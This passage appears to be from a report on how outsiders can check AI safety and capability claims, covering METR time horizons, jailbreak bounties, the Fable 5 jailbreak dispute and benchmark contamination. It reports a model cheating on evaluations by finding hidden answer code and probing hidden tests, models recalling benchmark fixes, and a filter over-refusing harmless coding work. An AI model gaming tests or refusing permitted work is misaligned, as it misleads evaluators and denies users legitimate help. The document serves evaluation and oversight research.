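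METR says its 2025 paper found that exponential growth fitted much better than the alternatives it tried. In that paper, METR ruled out a horizon that grows by the same number of minutes each year and one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. This is compatible with the analyst's result, because the analyst's curves are much closer to steady doubling over the years observed than either of those alternatives. METR also accepts that early data are a poor guide to where growth might level off, because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. The analyst seems to be right on this point. The data show rapid growth, but we can't tell from them whether it will continue at the same rate.

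Second, the analyst claimed that METR had greatly overstated the 80% horizons. The analyst distinguished between a task of average difficulty for its length and a task picked at random. Random tasks include some very hard ones, which lower the average success rate and so shorten the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while the analyst's figure for random tasks was 48 seconds.

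This criticism has held up less well. METR's researchers pointed out that their curve already includes easy and hard tasks of every length, so it comes closer to measuring success on random tasks than the analyst had assumed. The analyst then withdrew the claim that METR's method applied only to tasks of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model using the analyst's preferred definition and found 80% horizons for recent leading models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the analyst had treated errors in METR's estimates of task length as real differences in difficulty.

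The public data could not fully resolve this, because they give only an average time for each task. An outsider would need each person's time to separate timing errors from real differences in difficulty. The analyst thought that any 80% figure from such data would depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Outsiders therefore have good reason to distrust the precision of the 80% horizons, but the evidence doesn't show that the horizons are far too long, and they may even be too short.

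### The human times

The most serious objection concerns the people METR timed. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. METR had only 286 successful attempts for the 97 HCAST tasks in the original test, or about three per task. It paid people by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so someone unlikely to win the speed bonus could earn more by working slowly. In a separate comparison on problems from METR's own code, the code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. Witkin concludes that METR's horizons are inflated and that the graph "cannot be saved". METR had not commented when the article came out.

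METR accepts that its times are probably too long for experts who already know the project. It describes a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. In his note, Kwa defends the trend more than the individual horizons. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would also be five times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

Witkin answers that the errors probably aren't uniform, since expertise may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. If METR's times are right for one-minute tasks but increasingly too high for longer ones, so that a task timed at eight hours would really take an expert 96 minutes, then a measured doubling time of seven months would really be about nine and a half. Growth would be noticeably slower but still fast, because a fivefold error is small compared with the range of task lengths,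 which runs from seconds to many hours.

Errors in the time estimates for the longest tasks matter more for recent models. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Kwa reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that systematic errors in those estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

Another re-analysis shows how much can depend on these times. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon differently, based on where the AI and human results intersect. Its headline figure is more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as the people METR tested, the same method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level moves much less, from early to late 2026.

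Recomputing the results cannot show how long the tasks really take people. Checking that would require timing a new group of people with different pay and more relevant experience, but most of the tasks are private.

### Public tasks in the test

Witkin also used METR's repository to look for contamination. He could confirm 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks in the original test, and compared them with the risk ratings in the paper that introduced HCAST. Eleven groups had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Witkin concluded that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks carried some risk. But he counted groups, which can contain from one to twenty tasks, so the share of tasks could be quite different.

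In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry counted 34 tasks in version 1.1 (15%) that were publicly available along with their solutions. He then recalculated the horizons without them. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5–10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that fall came from four RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this kind of problem, so its scores may be genuine. Either way, a handful of tasks changed the model's horizon by almost five hours.

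Dropping doubtful tasks soon leaves outsiders with too little data. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* re-analysed the results by how METR had obtained the human completion times and how private the tasks were. One of METR's authors replied that the remaining tasks were of higher quality, but that using only those made the error bars on the trend about seven times as wide.

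### The correction of March 2026

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, which lowered them by up to 20%. The fitting method should have selected the values of h and β only by how well they explained the results, but it also subtracted a penalty, β², which favoured curves that fell less steeply.

The mistake mattered most for strong models because METR had few tasks near or beyond their horizons. The fitted curve had to match a model's successes on easier tasks and then continue into a region with little data. If the curve fell too gradually, the 50% horizon came out too long. The penalty also generally made 80% horizons too short. METR fixed the problem by making the penalty too weak to have any practical effect.

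METR doesn't say who found the mistake, either in Barry's note or in its *Progress Report* (2026), so we can't credit the discovery to outsiders. Outsiders could have found it, because when METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of its paper, it also released code for reproducing the figures. But anyone who only ran that code would have reproduced the mistake. To notice it, they would have had to read the fitting code, or write their own and ask why the results differed.

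Barry then tested other reasonable ways of fitting the curve, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of these alternatives gave estimates within METR's wide confidence intervals. In one experiment, he changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, and without them it could fall more steeply.

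### What outsiders can't check without the tasks

Outsiders can't tell from published scores whether the tasks were fair. When METR prepared version 1.1, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. These changes affected nearly a third of the original tasks, and outsiders had little chance of finding the faults in the private ones themselves.

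Outsiders also cannot repeat the runs on private tasks. Even METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from the first version. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed large changes to the harness, and some were too weak to affect the trend.

The problem is most serious when a model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a higher detected rate of cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. On one task, the model found hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

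METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and it considered none of the three figures robust.

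METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable at software and research than other leading models, and that it fell below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based the first judgement on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. METR had also used a version of the model without its usual safeguards and seen its raw reasoning, neither of which is available with a public account. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

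A table showing the result of every run, and whether METR had flagged it as cheating, would let outsiders recompute all three horizons. To check whether METR had flagged the right runs, they would also need to read transcripts of what the model did on each task, and those transcripts could reveal the private tasks and their answers.

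## Finding, reporting and acting on counterexamples

When an outsider's result contradicts a published safety claim, someone has to confirm the result, decide whether the claim covered that case, and get the published document changed. Developers usually control all three steps for claims about their own models. They also run programmes that pay people to find failures, but most require confidentiality, so the public seldom learns how many reports a company received or why it rejected some.

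### What a report needs

Suppose an outsider is testing the claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests and notices that it refuses less often when the requests use British spelling. A report that others can check would contain:

- **The claim:** the exact sentence from the system card, with its date and scope statement.
- **The smallest failing case:** two requests that differ only in spelling, one of which the model refuses and the other of which it answers.
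- **Expected and observed results:** about 376 refusals expected on 400 British-spelled requests, and 328 (82%) observed.
- **The version:** the model snapshot, system prompt, settings and grader, and the dates of the runs.
- **The steps:** everything needed to repeat the test, along with the raw answers.

Finding the smallest failing case means removing parts of a request until the failure disappears, then putting the last part back. This narrows down the cause and makes it easier to see whether the claim covers the case. Here the matched pair suggests a cause, but only the result on all 400 requests can refute the claim.

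The report also has to give the number of attempts, because models answer partly at random. If a request draws a harmful answer 30% of the time, someone who tries it five times has a 17% chance of seeing no failure, and may wrongly conclude that the report was mistaken. Some developers set a minimum success rate. In its public Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of attackers hijacking a user's AI agent only if the hijack works at least 50% of the time. This rule screens out flukes, but it also excludes real dangers, such as a hijack that works one time in ten, which has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

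### Deciding what the failure contradicts

Once someone has confirmed the failure, the developer can correct the claim, narrow it or defend it. In the spelling example, the developer could lower the published rate, restrict the claim to American spelling, or show that the outsider's grader had miscounted. Whichever it chooses, it should publish its reasons alongside the original claim.

A claim must be definite before anyone can find a counterexample to it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, quote a complaint by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini about InstaHide, a method for protecting private training data. Its creators called it private without defining the word. Carlini objected that without a definition, nobody could ever claim to have broken it.

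In June 2026, a dispute over a jailbreak took a commercial model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic defended the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, writing that government bodies, private organisations and its own staff had tested them for thousands of hours and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that bypasses the safeguards very broadly. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on June 9 the red-team lead at the UK's AI Security Institute announced "substantial progress" towards one. His team got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, its method sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's work.

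On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's report of a jailbreak had alarmed the department, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited by SiliconANGLE. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

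The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

A narrow jailbreak does not contradict Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal one, so the claim could be true as worded. But the government had to decide whether foreigners should have access to the models, and a narrow jailbreak could matter a great deal for that decision.

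Anthropic has since drafted a scale for grading such findings. It scores a cyber jailbreak on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scoring system and a shared playbook for responding.

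A jailbreak can refute a safety claim even if its severity score is zero. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when the draft assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. It would still refute a claim that the safeguards block all searches for software flaws. The scale also gives a jailbreak a higher score once it is public than while a trusted reporter keeps it secret. That makes sense as a measure of risk, but it gives a developer another reason to prefer that reporters stay quiet.

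### Who should decide

Someone other than the developer needs to judge whether a public claim still stands after a challenge. The developer has a product to sell, and once it has seen the evidence it can choose whichever reading of an ambiguous claim suits it. If it also keeps the reports confidential, nobody else can check whether it rejected good ones. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information according to the company's "sole criteria and discretion". A company can reasonably judge reports this way when it is only deciding how to spend its own bounty money.

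Challengers also make mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a paper that disputed the robustness of a defence against attacks on image classifiers. The challengers later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. The developer should therefore have a chance to respond and to supply logs that outsiders lack. It would be sensible for an independent team to rerun the failing case, the developer to reply, and a third party with no stake in the result to publish a decision with reasons.

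Such a process has been under discussion since at least October 2024, when researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the organisation Humane Intelligence held a workshop on outside evaluation. According to the technology-policy blog Freedom to Tinker, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a scheme at the workshop for "coordinated flaw disclosures". It adapts the way security researchers report software flaws and includes an adjudication process. Government bodies could also adjudicate, although in the Fable 5 dispute the US government both judged the risk and imposed the penalty, apparently without giving Anthropic detailed written reasons.

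### Keeping the challenge attached to the claim

A sound challenge does little good if readers find only the original document. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (September 2026) proposes a record that stays attached to a publication. Any challenge, resolution, correction or withdrawal is added after the original as a signed entry, and nobody may rewrite earlier entries. A correction must identify the version that replaces the old one.

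The protocol requires six separate checks before publication, covering the evidence, the computer runs, the reporting of measurements, human approval, what readers will see and the publication's history. Each check returns PASS, FAIL or CANNOT_VERIFY, and a strong result on one cannot make up for a weak result on another. Approval applies only to the exact version approved, so a developer that narrowed "94% of harmful requests" to "94% of harmful requests in American English" would have to get approval for the new sentence and run all six checks again.

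CANNOT_VERIFY would also be a useful verdict on counterexamples. If a company has retired the model snapshot that an outsider tested, nobody can reproduce the failure, so it would be wrong to record the challenge as either confirmed or rejected.

The protocol covers AI-assisted publications in general and doesn't determine whether a claim is true. The researchers had software explore 110,764 states of simplified models of the protocol, and none broke its rules. They have not tried it in the field, and no independent team has shown that it can build a working version from the specification alone. If a developer leaves out a challenge to a safety claim altogether, the remaining entries still look authentic, and readers see a claim that nobody appears to have disputed. Someone other than the developer therefore has to keep a copy of the challenges.

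### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want machine-learning conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They point out that the largest conferences generally cannot force authors to withdraw a flawed paper and have no process for attaching corrections. Critics end up publishing on social media or in less prominent publications. One peer-reviewed critique has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper it criticizes.

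Reviewers for the track would ask whether a critique is rigorous, concerns something central to the original paper, helps correct the record and changes the field's understanding. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. The track would also accept critiques of results that reproduce but don't support the conclusions drawn from them.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes, and several of them wrote refutations that the paper uses as examples. Their evidence is better at showing that the problem exists than how common it is.

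NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position-paper track and has since taken a step in this direction. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for such studies, an experimental official track of the 2026 conference. The track accepts confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce. Papers must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and they are not included in the NeurIPS proceedings.

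This is narrower than the proposed track and will not help much with companies' safety claims. Submissions must concern papers from leading machine-learning conferences and journals, so an outsider who disproved a refusal rate in a company's system card would have to publish the finding elsewhere.

### Bounty programmes

Developers have offered increasing sums to people who find failures. Most of the programmes test an implicit claim that the safeguards resist universal jailbreaks, especially ones that extract dangerous biological information. OpenAI began its first such bounty in July 2025 and opened another for GPT-5 in August on the same main terms. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* followed in April 2026. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward.

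| Programme | What participants must find | Top reward | Who may enter | May they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bio bounties, July and August 2025 | One prompt that gets answers to all ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 | People OpenAI invites or accepts | No, everything is confidential |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | One prompt that gets answers to all five biological questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | People OpenAI invites or accepts | No, everything is confidential |
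| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Applicants OpenAI accepts | They must sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, ongoing, terms of March 2026 | A new universal jailbreak for a set of harmful biological questions | $35,000 | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Agent hijacks, data leaks and similar abuse, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 | The public | The announcement does not say |

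The $7,500 figure comes from a news digest, Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and is less certain than the others. SecurityWeek reports that this programme follows the rules of OpenAI's existing security bounty, with some additions. The only OpenAI programme in the table that is open to the public therefore excludes the jailbreaks that would most directly contradict a claim about refusals.

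Anthropic has published more about what its testers found. In an early bounty, it asked participants to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from a model with prototype safety filters. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none got detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic later wrote that a bounty on the first generation of these filters had produced one universal jailbreak, though this probably refers to a different round. The filters had cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In 2025, Anthropic also ran a bounty on unreleased filters, which gave it a chance to fix failures before making any claim about a public product.

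*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a newer version without finding a universal jailbreak. It also gives the rate at which testers found weaknesses and the shortest time they needed to find one. These figures are more informative than the number of successes alone. By contrast, when OpenAI made its GPT-5.5 bounty permanent, its announcement didn't give the number of participants, the hours they spent or the number of jailbreaks they found.

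### Permission to test and to publish

Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but testing those safeguards requires such attempts. An outsider who sends hundreds of harmful requests may also look like an abuser and lose their account. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Many speakers at the October 2024 workshop agreed that outside evaluators needed more legal and technical protection.

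General protection was still largely a proposal in 2026, when Brundage and colleagues again recommended legal safe harbours. Bounties provide limited protection. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its latest model and filters, which they may use only for authorised testing. In return, they sign a confidentiality agreement. They may tell others that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

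Software security customarily uses coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the company a set time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes. The delay protects users while the company works on a fix, and the deadline stops the company from suppressing the report. Anthropic's bounty terms have no such deadline.

At the workshop, Carlini said that AI researchers had no comparable rules about whom to tell and when. He gave the example of a flaw in a model that many other companies have built into their products. Those companies stay exposed if the researcher tells only the developer, but telling them all makes a leak more likely.

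Anthropic may give only 60 days' notice before retiring a model, so a 90-day waiting period could end after the model is gone. The public would then learn of a failure that nobody could confirm. To prevent this, an independent team could repeat the test during the waiting period, or the developer could agree to keep the snapshot available until the dispute is over.

### Checking that a fix is real

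When a developer announces a fix for a counterexample, it makes a new claim. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked such claims on AITRAP, an online platform where 19 AI agents work on shared problems. A coordinating account had announced repairs to the platform's code. Lei and Lei found ten claims of a specific change to a specific file, and searched the code for each change.

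Eight of the ten announcements gave enough detail for others to look for the fix. Lei and Lei could not confirm four of those eight fixes in the place stated. In two cases the code was in a different file, and in a third it was in a file with the right name but in a directory they had not searched. They could not reproduce their own negative verdict on the fourth. Their paper names config.py as the file that should contain this fix and also reports finding the relevant code there, so the mistake may have been theirs.

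The result is therefore better evidence of inaccurate announcements than of missing repairs. The sample is tiny and comes from one system, which Lei and Lei help to run. They also checked only whether certain code was present, not whether it worked. Still, their difficulty with the fourth case illustrates that a re-check needs a written rule and a fixed copy of the system as much as the original test did.

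To verify a fix to a model's safeguards, a checker needs to test how the new version behaves. They should repeat the reported case many times. If an attack still works 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance that ten attempts will all fail, and it takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. The checker should also try variations that the reporter did not send to the developer, in case the fix blocks only the reported wording. Finally, they should send harmless requests, since a filter that rejects everything would pass the first two tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its newer filters flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation.

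### When nobody has reported a counterexample

Developers may cite a lack of counterexamples as support for a claim. The strength of that support depends on the chance, q, that a real fault would have led to a public report. If we ignore false reports, the absence of reports multiplies the odds that a fault exists by 1 − q.

Suppose a claim has a fault. There is a 50% chance that a capable person looks for it, a 40% chance that they find it if they look, and a 25% chance that they are allowed to publish what they find and choose to do so. The chance that the fault is published, q, is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%, so the lack of a published fault lowers the odds that one exists by only 5%. If the three chances were 90%, 80% and 90%, q would be about 65%, and the lack of a published fault would lower the odds by almost two thirds.

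A large total of testing hours can also be less reassuring than it seems. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,000 hours on average, they have a 57% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. This calculation treats all hours as equal, but results also depend on the testers' skill. The UK team found a limited jailbreak for Fable 5 in only a few hours, while the model's testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal one.

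Confidentiality agreements make a lack of public reports even harder to interpret. Someone who wins a confidential bounty cannot announce the discovery, so until the company publishes its results, the public cannot tell whether the programme found five universal jailbreaks or none.

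## Public and private test questions

When a developer publishes the 400 prompts behind its 94% refusal rate, outsiders can repeat the test and identify any prompts that aren't actually harmful. But the prompts may end up in the training data of later models, or engineers may tune a model to handle those 400 prompts without improving how it handles others. Private prompts avoid both problems, but outsiders have to take the owner's word that the prompts are sound and that no developer has seen them.

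The best-documented examples of this conflict are tests of coding and mathematics. They measure capability, not safety, but people have audited them closely and published the errors they found. Such errors can affect safety claims because OpenAI uses capability scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release. A test that marks correct answers as wrong makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

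### How questions leak

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include test questions and copies of them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for such text, measures the overlap. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes every 50-character piece of a question that starts at a new word and calculates

η = pieces found in the training text / all pieces.

A question counts as clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. If a question yields 25 pieces and 21 of them appear in the text, η is 84% and the question is dirty.

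This method misses reworded questions. Earlier research cited in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that even paraphrased or translated questions can raise a model's score. The checker also needs the training text, which the companies with the most capable models don't publish.

An agent with web access can also come across the original dataset during the test, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

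### Two public coding tests

In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a problem report from an open-source Python project and has to change the code to fix the problem. The model succeeds if the changed code passes automated tests that the model can't see. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or problem description for at least 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't include.

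The 59.4% amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. OpenAI chose problems that models found difficult, so that rate doesn't apply to the other 362. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered roughly when the project had added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some tasks, all three could recall the official fix or details of the problem's wording. OpenAI doesn't say how many, so outsiders can't work out how much this exposure raised the scores.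 Keeping the list of problems private might not have prevented the exposure, because the projects and their fixes were already public.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The next day, an outsider who had used Claude to audit 100 random tasks wrote that the new benchmark was much worse. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes many tests that barely checked the requested feature, and one that only a wrong answer could pass. In that case, the program had to decide whether the number 3 was "not one of" the values in a list. The list didn't contain 3, so the correct answer was "true", but the test expected "false". A commenter who later audited the whole set judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, reported this to the project and got no reply.

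OpenAI published its own audit in July and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of them broken, while a separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 of the test's tasks were sound, depending on which review is right. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Models may also have guessed unstated requirements or found the answers elsewhere. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories,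 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Faults in a test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so a count of broken tasks isn't enough to correct its score.

### A mostly private mathematics test

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. The hardest, Tier 4, are research-level problems. Epoch launched the test in November 2024 and has made only 12 problems public. In May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flagged problems.

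A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Earlier human reviews had suggested that only about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a guide to the update by the consultancy Digital Applied. All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed much the same.

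Digital Applied, relying on secondary sources, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5%. The first score was 17 of the 48 private problems. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems, so the corrections could have raised the total to at most 29, or about 71% of the 41 private problems that remained. They could therefore explain nearly all of the rise, but only if GPT-5.5 gained credit on every corrected problem. Other differences between the two runs probably contributed. Whatever caused the rise, a claim in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 could solve only a third of these problems would have greatly understated its ability.

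| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | All 500 | 731 | 12 of 350 |
| Who found the errors | OpenAI, which had curated the set; others had documented some earlier | Two outsiders, then OpenAI | Epoch, which runs the test |
| When | 18 months after release | One day after OpenAI recommended it; OpenAI's own audit took over four months | 18 months after launch |
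| Faulty questions | At least 59.4% of 138 audited | About 30% | 42% |
| Corrected scores | None published with the audit | None published with the audit | Higher for all models |

Three cases can't prove whether public or private questions lead people to find errors sooner. The tests differ in subject and size, and people audited them for different reasons. Better AI tools may also explain when the errors were found, since Epoch's review and the SWE-bench Pro audits relied on them. Because the tasks were public, a stranger could challenge OpenAI's recommendation within a day and show the evidence. Few people could have done that for FrontierMath. But OpenAI kept recommending the test for months, so public questions don't guarantee a quick correction.

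### Trusting the owner of a private test

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems it first commissioned. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal.

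OpenAI said o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems. In April 2025, Epoch measured about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had used a prerelease version of the model and that the set of problems had since changed. Outsiders couldn't work out how much each change affected the score, because they didn't have the earlier model or the problems.

Epoch AI tries to detect unfair advantages by withholding some material from OpenAI. When it tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier tiers. The model solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it couldn't. According to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, neither difference is statistically significant.

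These results give no clear sign of cheating, but they can't rule out a moderate advantage. With only 53 problems in the withheld group, the gap on Tiers 1–3 would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant. The withheld Tier 4 problems may also be easier. Epoch could check this by comparing OpenAI's gap with that of a rival that has seen neither group.

Answers to private questions can also be publicly available. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

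### Publishing some of the questions

A test's owner can publish a random sample of the questions and keep the rest private. Outsiders check the sample and use its error rate to estimate the rate for the whole test. Even a small sample can reveal a serious problem. If 42% of a test's questions are faulty, the chance that 12 random ones are all sound is 0.58¹², or about one in 700, compared with 54% if only 5% are faulty. The method works only if the owner chooses the sample at random instead of picking the best questions, and if outsiders can recognise an error, which is difficult in research mathematics.

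The private questions can then help detect whether a model was trained on the public ones. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, recommends reserving a random share of the questions when the test is built. Suppose a developer publishes a random 200 of its 400 harmful prompts, and a later model refuses 97% of those but 88% of the private ones. The nine-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Because the split was random, the most likely explanation is that the model or its developer used the public prompts.

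### A neutral body with semi-private questions

An organisation independent of the developers can hold the questions, run every model itself and publish the scores. Outsiders then need to trust one organisation instead of each developer. But the questions are only semi-private, because the organisation has to send them to companies' servers to test hosted models. A company could save the questions and write its own answers to them. The organisation can reduce this risk by getting companies to promise not to store the questions, and by keeping a second set that it rarely uses.

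The neutral body also needs to disclose who funds it and who has seen the questions. FrontierMath had an independent operator from the start, but the operator couldn't at first tell the public who was paying.

### Replacing the questions

A model can't have been trained on questions written after its training ended. In First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, mathematicians gave four AI systems ten problems that were not in their training data, and an anonymous jury of specialists graded the answers, Nature reports. *SDEval* (2025) applies the same idea to safety by generating new versions of tests for models that handle images as well as text.

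Someone has to keep writing and checking new questions, which stay new only briefly. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) warns that a developer can get hold of a test the same day it is created. New questions may also contain new errors or be harder than the old ones, so someone has to run older models on them before comparing scores.

Tests that use unsolved mathematics problems don't need to hide the answers, because nobody knows them. Epoch AI has published 68 such problems and checks proposed proofs with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, Epoch AI acknowledges that the Lean versions of the problems may contain mistakes. Safety testers can rarely use this approach, because no program can prove that an answer to a harmful request was safe.

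### Publishing questions after retirement

A test's owner can keep the questions private while the test is in use and publish them once it has been replaced. Publishing a hash of the questions at the start commits the owner to them. The owner should also release the models' saved answers and grades.

Outsiders may then find errors too late to influence the decision that relied on the score, but they can still correct the record and learn whether the owner's claims have usually been accurate. None of the three tests above shows how well this works, since OpenAI's two recommendations were for public tasks and Epoch has kept nearly all of FrontierMath private.

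### Marking the questions

Some test owners put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every file of their test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model reproduces the string, its training data almost certainly included one of those files.

A canary string keeps test questions out of training data only if developers choose to filter for it, as *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out. It also fails if someone copies the questions without the string. Few tests include canaries, and *Excess Separability* notes that four of the most widely used (ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU) have none.

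Owners can also mark the wording of their questions by having a language model rewrite each one while favouring words from a secret "green" list. In one example from *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), this raised the share of green tokens from 47% to 73% without changing what the question asked. A model that trains on the rewritten questions picks up a slight preference for green words, which someone with the list can test for. The method works better on larger tests because they provide more text.

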